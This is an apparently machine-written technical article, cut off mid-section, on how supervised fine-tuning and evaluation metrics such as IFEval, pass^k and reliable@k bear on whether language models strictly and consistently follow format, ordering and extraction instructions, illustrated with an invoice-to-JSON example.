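# Training language models by supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions strictly and consistently

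## What separates roughly following an instruction from strictly complying with it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on prompts paired with desired answers, so that the model imitates the answers. It is the usual first step in turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook The RLHF Book, gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

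A model can respond to a request and still get the details wrong. It may return exactly the requested JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data) on one attempt, then put a friendly sentence before it on the next. The added sentence hardly matters to a person, but it can halt software that reads the output.

### One invoice, four answers

Suppose an accounting program sends a model this prompt:

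```
Extract the supplier, the due date and the total from the invoice below.
Return only JSON, with the keys in this order: supplier, due_date, total.
If the invoice does not give a value, write null.
```

Invoice 2207, 31 March 2026. Harbour Print Ltd.
400 flyers, A5. Total: 186.00 euros.
```

The invoice has no due date. Here are four answers that a model might plausibly give:

| Answer | Text | Constraint it breaks |
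|---|---|---|
| Exact | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00}` | None |
| Wrapped in a sentence | `Here is the data you asked for: {"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00}` | Return only JSON |
| Keys reordered | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "total": 186.00, "due_date": null}` | Key order |
| Missing value invented | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": "2026-04-30", "total": 186.00}` | Null for a missing value |

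A clerk can skip the opening words of the wrapped answer and find three correct values, but a JSON parser fails at the letter H, because no JSON text can begin with it, and returns an error. Whether the reordered answer fails depends on the program reading it. The JSON standard treats an object's keys as unordered, so an ordinary parser accepts the answer. The order matters only if a program takes values by position or compares the text with a stored copy.

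The invented date is the most dangerous of these errors because it can be caught only by checking it against the invoice. The output still parses, its keys are in order, and a clerk who knows that many invoices fall due after thirty days may find 30 April reasonable.

### Strict and approximate compliance

A *constraint* is a requirement in the prompt that an answer either meets or breaks, such as a length limit, a required order or a schema (a machine-readable description of the fields, types and nesting an output must have). An answer shows *strict compliance* if it meets every constraint exactly as stated, without needing repair by the reader or a program. It shows *approximate compliance* if it does the task but misses at least one constraint, often by a little. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centric models, applies the same standard in its strict test setting, which allows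 no deviations.

The clause about repair matters because developers routinely repair outputs. The radiology pipeline in *templar* (2026) strips Markdown fences (the rows of backticks that mark off a code block) and reasoning text before it parses a model's JSON. Even then, 115 of 409 outputs (28.1%) failed to parse, mostly because the text broke off early. Counting the other 294 as compliant would measure the clean-up code as well as the model.

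*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark that scores each answer both strictly and loosely. The strict check tests the answer as written. The loose check also tests versions with the first line, the last line or Markdown emphasis removed, alone and in combination, and passes the answer if any version complies. An opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" therefore doesn't make an answer fail the loose check. Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose check can also pass answers that don't follow the instruction, for instance when removing a line brings an overlong text under its word limit.

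Even specialists can easily overlook approximate compliance. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a popular fine-tuning tool, includes a demonstration prompt to name the capital of France in one word. The sample output is a six-word sentence, "The capital of France is Paris.", and it appears directly below a statement that the trained model can now follow instructions.

Whether an added sentence counts as a fault depends on who will read the answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a developer who asks for an HTML form with no Markdown formatting (OpenAI, 2025). An answer that opens with "Sure!" violates the guidance, since the developer may well insert the output straight into a file. If the prompt doesn't mention formatting, the answer with the friendly opening is better. (OpenAI's *Model Release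 Notes* record a revision of the Spec in August 2026, but the changes they list by name concern other matters.) A general-purpose assistant thus has to include the preamble in chat but drop it because of a few words in the prompt, which makes mistakes easy.

### Constant errors and oscillation

*Oscillation* is when a model switches between strict and approximate compliance across repeated runs or slightly different prompts. A model that wraps its JSON in a sentence every time is making a constant error, not oscillating. That error is comparatively easy to fix, because a developer who has seen it once can remove the sentence with one line of code. An intermittent error may not appear in testing at all.

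Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, asked five small open models to turn each of five fictional doctors' notes into a JSON record. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently put a formatting tag around the JSON, and Mistral returned clean JSON each time, but gpt-oss:20b added the tag only occasionally. The sample is tiny, and the prompt told the models not to deviate from the JSON structure but did not expressly ban a tag. Even so, the difference between consistent and occasional tagging matters when separating rough from strict compliance.

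*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses the statistical terms bias and variance to divide a model's error into the part that recurs from sample to sample and the part that changes. A model that always reorders the invoice keys shows pure bias, while one that reorders them on three runs in ten shows a good deal of variance. A developer who tries the prompt once on the second model will probably see nothing wrong.

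Repeating one prompt reveals only some of a model's switching between passing and failing. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study *cousin prompts*, which have nearly the same intent but differ in wording, in an added requirement or in a constraint's value. In a pilot experiment, they took 48 prompts with a length constraint and changed only the type of limit and the number of words. For the model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Changing only the wording can also reduce compliance. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), compliance with exact-count instructions was 20.5 percentage points lower with a logically related wording built on "avoid" than with a plain affirmative one. Negative phrasing cannot fully explain the drop, because compliance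 also fell by 18.2 points when an affirmative instruction placed its target later.

A difference between two answers counts as oscillation only if one answer meets a stated constraint and the other breaks it. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the choice doesn't matter. If the invoice prompt had asked for "the data as JSON", without the word "only", a bare object and an object with an introduction would both have been fair answers. The prompt also has no rule about spaces after colons, so a change in spacing breaks no constraint.

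Graham and colleagues also found that versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves much more than leading chat models, which rarely did. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both ambiguity and indifference, and sampled each model 20 times per question. The contradictions concerned opinions, advice and self-descriptions, so the result only suggests that the same may happen with output formats.

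### Four kinds of instruction, and who can check them

Instructions of four kinds raise the problem in different forms.

- **Extraction** asks for values from a source text, with a stated marker such as null for anything the source lacks.
- **Format** instructions fix the outward shape of an answer, such as JSON alone or a word limit.
- **Ordering** instructions fix a sequence of keys, list items or steps.
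- **The refusal boundary** is the line between requests that a model should answer and requests that it should decline.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models on multiple-choice questions that include the line "Return only one letter: A, B, C, or D." A model that picks the right option and then explains it has done the task but broken the format constraint.

Strictly complying with a requested format can also be wrong when the model should refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user demands a YES or NO answer on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either word could disclose private information, so the Model Spec calls for a refusal in ordinary text.

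Code can check some constraints, but others need judgement. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as "write 450 to 500 words", and left out requests like "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard. Code can misjudge even the verifiable instructions. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, a plain text comparison marks the response as a failure, though most readers would accept it.

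In the invoice example, a few lines of code can test whether the answer contains only JSON and whether the keys are in order. The null rule is harder to test, because code can check that `due_date` holds a date but can't detect that the date is invented unless someone has already recorded that the invoice lacks one. Checking refusals usually requires a judge too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used language models to sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and two such judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled.

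Models seldom make syntax errors in short JSON outputs. All nine models in *LatentMD* (2026) produced parseable JSON every time, at every depth of nesting, although several often broke Python code that contained triple quotation marks. Syntax errors are more common with smaller models and longer outputs. One of the five models that Hartnett and colleagues tried left out commas in two responses, and most of the failures in *templar* came from truncation. Other faults tend to be in the text around the JSON object, like the added sentence, or in its contents, like the invented date.

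### How supervised fine-tuning works

SFT uses a set of examples, each with a prompt and the answer the developer wants. For the invoice task, one example would contain the full prompt and the exact answer from the table. Software joins the two, adds markers that show who is speaking (the chat template), and splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.

The model then runs over the sequence. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, given all the tokens before it. Training compares that prediction with the token that actually comes next in the example. The penalty, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, summed over the sequence:

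$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The factor $m_t$ includes or excludes each token's term from the sum. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models trained on Bangla mathematics problems, uses the same notation, with $m_t = 1$ for answer tokens and $m_t = 0$ for prompt tokens, and averages the sum over all examples.

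The first token of the exact invoice answer is the opening brace. If the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. At a probability of 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, so the brace becomes a little more probable after this prompt and openings such as "Here is" a little less so. SFT consists entirely of repeating this update. The RLHF Book notes that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining and differs mainly in the data and the switch $m_t$.

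Setting $m_t$ to zero for the prompt is known as *prompt masking*. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, about 95% of an unmasked loss would fall on the prompt, and the model would mostly learn to reproduce text that the user supplies anyway. With masking, the model still receives the whole prompt as input and uses it to predict every token of the answer. Hugging Face's trainer masks the prompt by default when the data come as prompt and answer pairs.

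SFT is often only the first stage of training. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, presented in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people wrote demonstrations for supervised training and then ranked model outputs for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

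### Temperature and greedy decoding

A trained model supplies probabilities, and the software that runs it still has to choose a token at every step. In *sampling*, it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The software divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each token by $T$ before it turns the scores into probabilities:

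$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that, after the invoice prompt, the opening brace has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and the word "Here" has the remaining 0.2. One run in five then starts with a sentence. At temperature 0.5 the share drops to about one in seventeen, and at temperature 2 it rises to one in three. A developer can therefore make a model look more or less consistent by changing the temperature, without changing its weights.

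*Greedy decoding*, which most software offers as temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. This removes random variation between runs of the same prompt, but the output can still switch between similar prompts. In the invoice example, greedy decoding would produce the brace on every run. If a slightly different invoice lowered the brace's probability to 0.49, greedy decoding would produce the sentence on every run instead.

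In practice, greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not remove every difference between runs either. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's verdict changed between seeds on 23.6% of requests at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0. Across the four models, the figure at temperature 0 ranged from 4.9% to 12.0%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models and partly to the judge. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

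## How can inconsistent compliance be measured?

Researchers usually measure compliance by giving a model each prompt in a fixed set once and counting the answers that meet every constraint. IFEval established this method in 2023. Zhou and colleagues built its 541 prompts by appending one to three checkable instructions to plain requests, such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand. The instructions include word limits, keyword counts, JSON output and a ban on commas.

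### IFEval's four scores

IFEval produces four scores from one set of answers. *Prompt-level* accuracy gives credit only when an answer meets all the instructions in its prompt, while *instruction-level* accuracy counts every instruction separately. Each has a strict and a loose version. Zhou and colleagues published these results for two models of the time:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
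|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

Only the strict prompt-level score measures the rate of strict compliance. The instruction-level score is always higher than the prompt-level score for a model that tends to miss one requirement out of several.

The gap between the loose and strict scores is the share of answers that fail as written but pass once the loose check has removed a first line, a last line or Markdown emphasis. For GPT-4, the prompt-level gap of 2.4 points amounts to 13 prompts, about a tenth of its strict failures. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Brazilian models, gives 83.7% strict and 88.4% loose for GPT-4o, so nearly three in ten of that model's strict failures passed the loose check. A developer who finds a wide gap can start by checking opening lines, closing lines and emphasis.

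The gap is only a rough count of near misses, though. The loose check can produce false passes, as Zhou and colleagues warn, and it also fails many answers that have only small faults. It would fail the wrapped invoice answer from the previous section, because the friendly sentence and the JSON are on the same line and the check can't remove one without the other. An answer with its keys in the wrong order, or with nine bullet points instead of the ten requested, also fails both checks. Some papers, such as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), average the four scores into one, which hides the gap.

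IFEval now barely separates good models. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, a leaderboard that collects published scores, tracked 151 models in November 2026, and the best had 96.8%. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B had 96.7%, and Sarvam-105B, a far larger model, had 96.5%. With 541 prompts, a difference of 0.2 points is about one prompt. The scores also come from different settings. Sarvam.ai reports strict prompt-level accuracy averaged over four samples at temperature 1, Liquid AI used temperature 0.6, and two other entries in the top 25 are loose scores. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), IFEval had the narrowest range of the four benchmarks compared, from 56.7% to 95.1%, even though the 66 models go back to 2024.

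Harder constraints bring the scores down again. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three constraints from the newer benchmark IFBench over conversations of four to ten user turns. It keeps a task only if a strong model solved it at least once in eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, complied fully on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Many of the constraints require exact control of the text, such as putting a keyword at a given word position.

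### How constraints compound

Suppose a model meets constraint $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its success on one constraint is independent of its success on the others. The chance that an answer meets all $m$ constraints is then the product

$$P(\text{strict compliance}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i .$$

If a model satisfies each of five constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it satisfies all five in a fraction $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ of its answers. Almost one answer in four therefore breaks at least one constraint, even though the model scores well on each constraint separately.

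Correlated failures change the result. If all five failures always fall on the same answers, the model complies 95% of the time. If no two failures ever coincide, each constraint spoils its own 5% of the answers and the rate is 75%. Whatever the correlation, the joint rate must lie between these limits:

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{strict compliance}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i ,$$

with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. When the individual rates are high, the product is close to the lower limit, so correlation has much more room to raise the joint rate than to reduce it. A developer who has only per-constraint scores can use the product as a cautious estimate, but counting fully compliant answers directly is better.

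Xu and colleagues provide a test of the formula. Their models' average compliance rate fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so adding a constraint did not make the others harder to meet. They conclude that the compliance rate shrinks roughly multiplicatively, and each added constraint did multiply it by about 0.61.

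However, the success rate would fall much more steeply if a model's successes on each constraint were independent. A model that meets a single constraint 40.7% of the time would meet all three constraints in a task only about 17% as often, and a model that starts at 16.4% would do so less than 3% as often. Both models kept about a third of their single-constraint rate, so successes on the same task must be positively correlated. One likely reason is that some tasks and constraint types are easy for every model. Another is the filter, which removed combinations that the strong model could not satisfy together.

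### What an average conceals

An average compliance rate doesn't show whether a model complies on some runs of a prompt and fails on others, even when the score is strict and prompt-level. Suppose model A complies on every run of 80% of prompts and never on the other 20%, while model B has a 0.8 probability of complying on each run of any prompt. Both average 80%, whether the developer runs each prompt once or a hundred times. The difference appears in the share of prompts that a model passes on ten runs out of ten, which is 80% for model A and about 11% ($0.8^{10}$) for model B.

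The two models need different remedies. Model A fails on the same prompts every time, so retrying doesn't help, but its developer can list those prompts and look for what they share. Model B has no fixed set of failing prompts, but a program that checks each answer and retries once after a failure would raise its compliance rate to 96%.

Comparing verdicts between runs of the same prompt separates the two models. If a prompt passes with probability $p$, two independent runs give different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$. After $n$ runs with $c$ passes, the estimate

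$$D_{\text{run}} = \frac{2c(n-c)}{n(n-1)}$$

is correct on average, even for small $n$. The mean of $D_{\text{run}}$ over all prompts, which may be called the *disagreement rate*, is 0 for model A and 0.32 for model B.

### Repeating one prompt: pass^k

Software that uses the first answer it receives needs a model that complies every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score for this purpose while testing customer-service agents, which are models that look up and change records on a customer's behalf. Their score, pass^k, is the chance that all of $k$ independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ trials, they estimate it as

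$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

The estimated probability that a model complies $k$ times in a row is the number of ways to pick $k$ trials from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to pick $k$ from all the trials. With eight successes in ten trials and $k = 3$, the estimate is 56/120, or 0.47. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, but this method overestimates the probability on average.

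The older score pass@k has a similar name to pass^k but measures the chance that *at least one* of $k$ trials succeeds. It rises with $k$, while pass^k falls. In the same example, pass@k equals 1 because only two trials failed, so any three must include a success. Researchers use pass@k for tasks such as writing code, where tests can identify a working answer.

On 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded about 61% of the time in single trials, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With the same average, a type A model would have scored 61% on pass^8 and a type B model 2%. GPT-4o fell between the two, so it was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. A second language model played the customer and worded its messages differently each time, so the trials did not repeat exactly the same prompt.

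*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. The ratio is 1 for model A and 0.64 for model B. It is easy to compute from existing results, but it is not fully independent of the average, since it rises as models like B improve.

### Changing the prompt: reliable@k and IFEval++

Even a model with a perfect pass^10 may fail when someone rewords the request. Dong and colleagues therefore defined *reliable@k* on groups of $k$ cousin prompts. The model answers each prompt once, and the group counts as a success only if all $k$ answers comply. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 such groups of ten. Each contains one IFEval prompt and nine variations on it, three of each of these types:

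- Rephrasing changes the wording but leaves the task and the constraints alone.
- Distractor addition attaches a further, compatible requirement. The verifier still checks only the original constraints.
- Reconfiguration changes a constraint's value, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. If a constraint has no value to change, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

A language model wrote the variations, so some could have been contradictory or inconsistent with the code that checks them. Dong and colleagues screened them with another model, GPT-5-mini, whose instructions included the checking code. When they planted errors to test this validity checker, it caught 898 of 900 flawed cases in development and 2,997 of 3,000 in a later test.

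Dong and colleagues also corrected faults in IFEval found through manual review and reports from other users. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but IFEval's code could count only the letters a to z. Another required the letter o at least six times, but the code tested for fewer than six. A third required the model both to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table shows six of them. For three, it also gives pass^10 scores, calculated from ten samples at temperature 1, on the original IFEval prompts.

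| Model | IFEval accuracy | pass^10 | reliable@10 | Relative fall from accuracy to reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | – | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-IT-27B | 84.3% | – | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | – | 22.2% | 61.8% |

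GPT-5's score fell the least of all 46 models, yet it failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups. Llama's pass^10, the share of prompts it passed in all ten runs, was 85.6%. If Llama had passed every prompt with the same probability of 0.921, that share would have been about 44%, so on most prompts sampling hardly changed the verdict. Changing the prompt lowered Llama's score by about three times as many points as repeating it.

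The order of the models changed too. Gemma-3-IT-27B rose from 17th among the open models on accuracy to 7th on reliable@10, passing Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B but more reliable. Exact ranks mean little, since only 2.2 points separate second place from eighth among the open models. Still, the reversals show that the model with higher accuracy on single prompts is not always the more reliable one.

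Rewording reduced compliance less than the other changes did. For Llama, all four answers complied in 88.9% of groups made up of an original and its three rephrasings, compared with 80.0% with distractors and 80.6% with changed values or tasks. The type of constraint mattered even more. Averaged over six strong models, the rate for titles fell only from 99.1% to 96.0%, but the rate for JSON fell from 92.5% to 56.8%. Writing entirely in capitals had the worst result, falling from 79.7% to 38.7%. The JSON result rests on only 17 groups, but JSON is the constraint that matters most to software like the invoice program.

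The pilot experiment, in which changing a limit from 600 to 610 words could turn passes into failures, tested only changes in constraint values. Dong and colleagues put 76 limits, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, into each of the 48 prompts and phrased each limit as "at least", "at most" or "around", which produced 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B was least consistent with "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B was also inconsistent.

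Several limitations affect how to read these results:

- A fall in reliable@10 does not have to mean oscillation. Some variations are simply harder than the original, and a model that always fails the hard one loses the group without any inconsistency.
- Faulty test prompts compound just as constraints do. If 1% of the variations were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of the groups would contain one, and every model would fail those groups. GPT-5's score does put a ceiling on the problem, since no more than 21.6% of groups can be impossible.
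- The code checks only the constraints. An answer with exactly four paragraphs of nonsense passes.
- All the prompts are in English, and a full run takes ten times as many answers as IFEval.
- The main results use greedy decoding and one answer per prompt, so they contain no information about variation between runs.

### Variation at temperature zero

Dong and colleagues chose greedy decoding partly because they regarded it as reproducible, but Larsen's tests showed that verdicts can still change between runs.

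Larsen attributed this partly to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. To work faster, servers process several users' requests together as a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The model's scores for the next token then shift slightly. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, the shift can reverse their order, and everything after that point may differ.

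Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the top-scoring token in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared the model's scores when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when the model processed each text alone a second time, which confirms that batching caused the changes. At a rate of 0.19%, if positions behaved independently, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change.

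Whether the effect appears depends on technical details. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt to Qwen3-8B whose greedy answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Numerical precision matters most. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was tested on competition mathematics across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With 16-bit numbers in the common BF16 format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory, the variation almost disappeared.

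A changed token does not always break a constraint. It is most likely to do so when the token that decides compliance is nearly tied with another, as when the opening brace of the invoice answer has a probability of 0.51 and "Here" has 0.49. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that token probabilities shift noticeably between runs when they lie between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Training that makes the right token overwhelmingly likely should therefore reduce this kind of variation as well as the ordinary kind. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried a direct version of this by fine-tuning with an added penalty for small gaps between the top two tokens. The share of answers to maths problems that differed anywhere between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

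Greedy decoding can also misrepresent how a model behaves in use. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning on, fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding and used up its token budget on 907 of 1,245 tasks (73%). With the developer's recommended sampling settings, this happened on 2.1% of tasks. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

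### A protocol for separating the causes

To test whether fine-tuning has made a model more consistent, a developer needs to vary one thing at a time. The following design combines repeated runs with cousin prompts.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Prompt, settings, hardware; greedy decoding, one request at a time | Share of verdicts that change, ideally zero |
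| Sampling | The random draw, at the temperature used in practice | Prompt and settings | Disagreement rate and pass^10 |
| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt | Task, input data, constraints and their values | Extra disagreement between wordings |
| Values | A word limit, a key name or a required order | Task, input data and the rest of the wording | Extra disagreement between values |

A reasonable test size is 100 tasks typical of the intended use, each with an original prompt, three rewordings and three changes of value. Ten runs per prompt produce 7,000 answers, plus 200 for a control with two runs of each original. For the invoice program, one rewording might be "Reply with a JSON object and nothing else", and one change of value might put the total before the supplier.

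The model version, system prompt, chat template, numerical precision and token limit should match the planned use and stay fixed. Even a seemingly irrelevant system prompt can matter. When Dong and colleagues gave models various personas, some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. Empty and truncated answers should count as failures, since the user receives nothing usable, but also counting them separately helps with diagnosis.

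*Separating wording from sampling.* Two wordings of one task will produce some different verdicts by chance alone, so the useful quantity is the disagreement beyond that. If the first wording passes with probability $p_1$ and the second with $p_2$, a run of one and a run of the other disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within each wording leaves

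$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big] = (p_1 - p_2)^2 .$$

For instance, if two wordings of an instruction have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5, two runs with different wordings have different outcomes 50% of the time, while two runs with the same wording do so 34% of the time on average. The difference of 16 percentage points is due to wording. The same calculation works for constraint values. Averaging the results over tasks shows whether to work on the model's randomness, its sensitivity to phrasing or its handling of particular values.

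*Confidence intervals.* Ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how a model handles prompts in general. Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts ten times each on models A and B. A formula that treats each model's 1,000 answers as independent gives both models a 95% interval of 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. That is right for model B, but model A gets the same result every time it runs a given prompt, so the repeats add no information and the true margin is 7.8 points. The remedy is to calculate a *clustered* standard error, which is based on how the 100 prompts' individual pass rates vary. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

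When a test includes several versions of each task, all versions of a task should be in the same cluster. For pass^10 and the disagreement measures, the simplest way to calculate a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the interval. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the developer should test both models on the same tasks, which must not appear in the training data, and calculate the interval for the difference in scores.

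A few passing runs are weak evidence that a model complies consistently. A model that breaks a constraint on one run in twenty has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on a single prompt is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 runs without a failure.

A verifier's mistakes can make a model look inconsistent. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of compliant answers at random, even a model that always complies will pass all ten runs on only 74% of prompts. Code is a better verifier wherever it can check the instruction, because it gives the same verdict on the same text every time. But the faults in IFEval show that code needs testing too.

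Raw agreement rates overstate how consistently models judge answers. Xu and colleagues had three judging models score the same answers against written criteria, such as keeping a persona. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the items. But most items pass whichever model judges them, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Switching judges changed an evaluated model's score by 7.1 points on average, though it barely changed the ranking. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same judge and judging prompt throughout.

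A person can estimate the verifier's error by reading a random sample of, say, 100 answers that it passed and 100 that it failed. If $q$ is the share of all answers that the verifier passed, $a$ is the share of sampled passes that really comply, and $b$ is the share of sampled failures that really comply, the corrected compliance rate is $qa + (1-q)b$. For example, with $q = 0.90$, $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.20$, the corrected rate is 91.1%. The correction is small, but a fifth of the sampled failures were the verifier's mistakes, which a developer should fix before training the model to avoid such failures.

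## Why does imitating examples leave a model complying only some of the time?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in its examples, including their faults. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 invoice prompts with answers. 900 of the answers comply with the prompt by giving only JSON, and the other 100 open with "Here is the data". If nothing in a prompt indicates which kind of answer will follow, the training loss is lowest for a model that complies 90% of the time.

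### Why 90% compliant data lead to a 90% compliant model

Let $q$ be the share of training answers that comply, and $p$ the probability that the model complies. For simplicity, let the first token decide the matter, so that the model writes either the opening brace or "Here". Each compliant example contributes $-\ln p$ to the loss at that token and each faulty one contributes $-\ln(1-p)$. The average loss and its derivative are

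$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} .$$

The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at $p = q$. With $q = 0.9$ it takes these values:

| Model's probability of complying | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.346 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 |

A model that complies 99.9% of the time does hardly better by this measure than one that complies half the time, because its loss on each faulty example is 6.9. If a model already complies on 95% of runs, training on these data makes it comply less often.

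The result also holds when there are more than two possible answers. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. A model that minimizes the loss therefore reproduces every frequency in the data, including that of faults late in an answer.

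A model that complies on 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of complying on ten runs in a row (pass^10). Training on data in which 99% of the examples comply raises that chance to 90%.

### Greedy decoding turns a rate into a switch

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model that gives the brace a probability of 0.9 writes it on every run, and the 10% of faulty examples have no visible effect. If only 40% of the examples comply, the model writes "Here" on every run.

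With more than two possible openings, greedy decoding can choose the brace even when its probability is below one half. If the brace has probability 0.4 and "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" have 0.2 each, the model complies every time, although most of the training answers did not.

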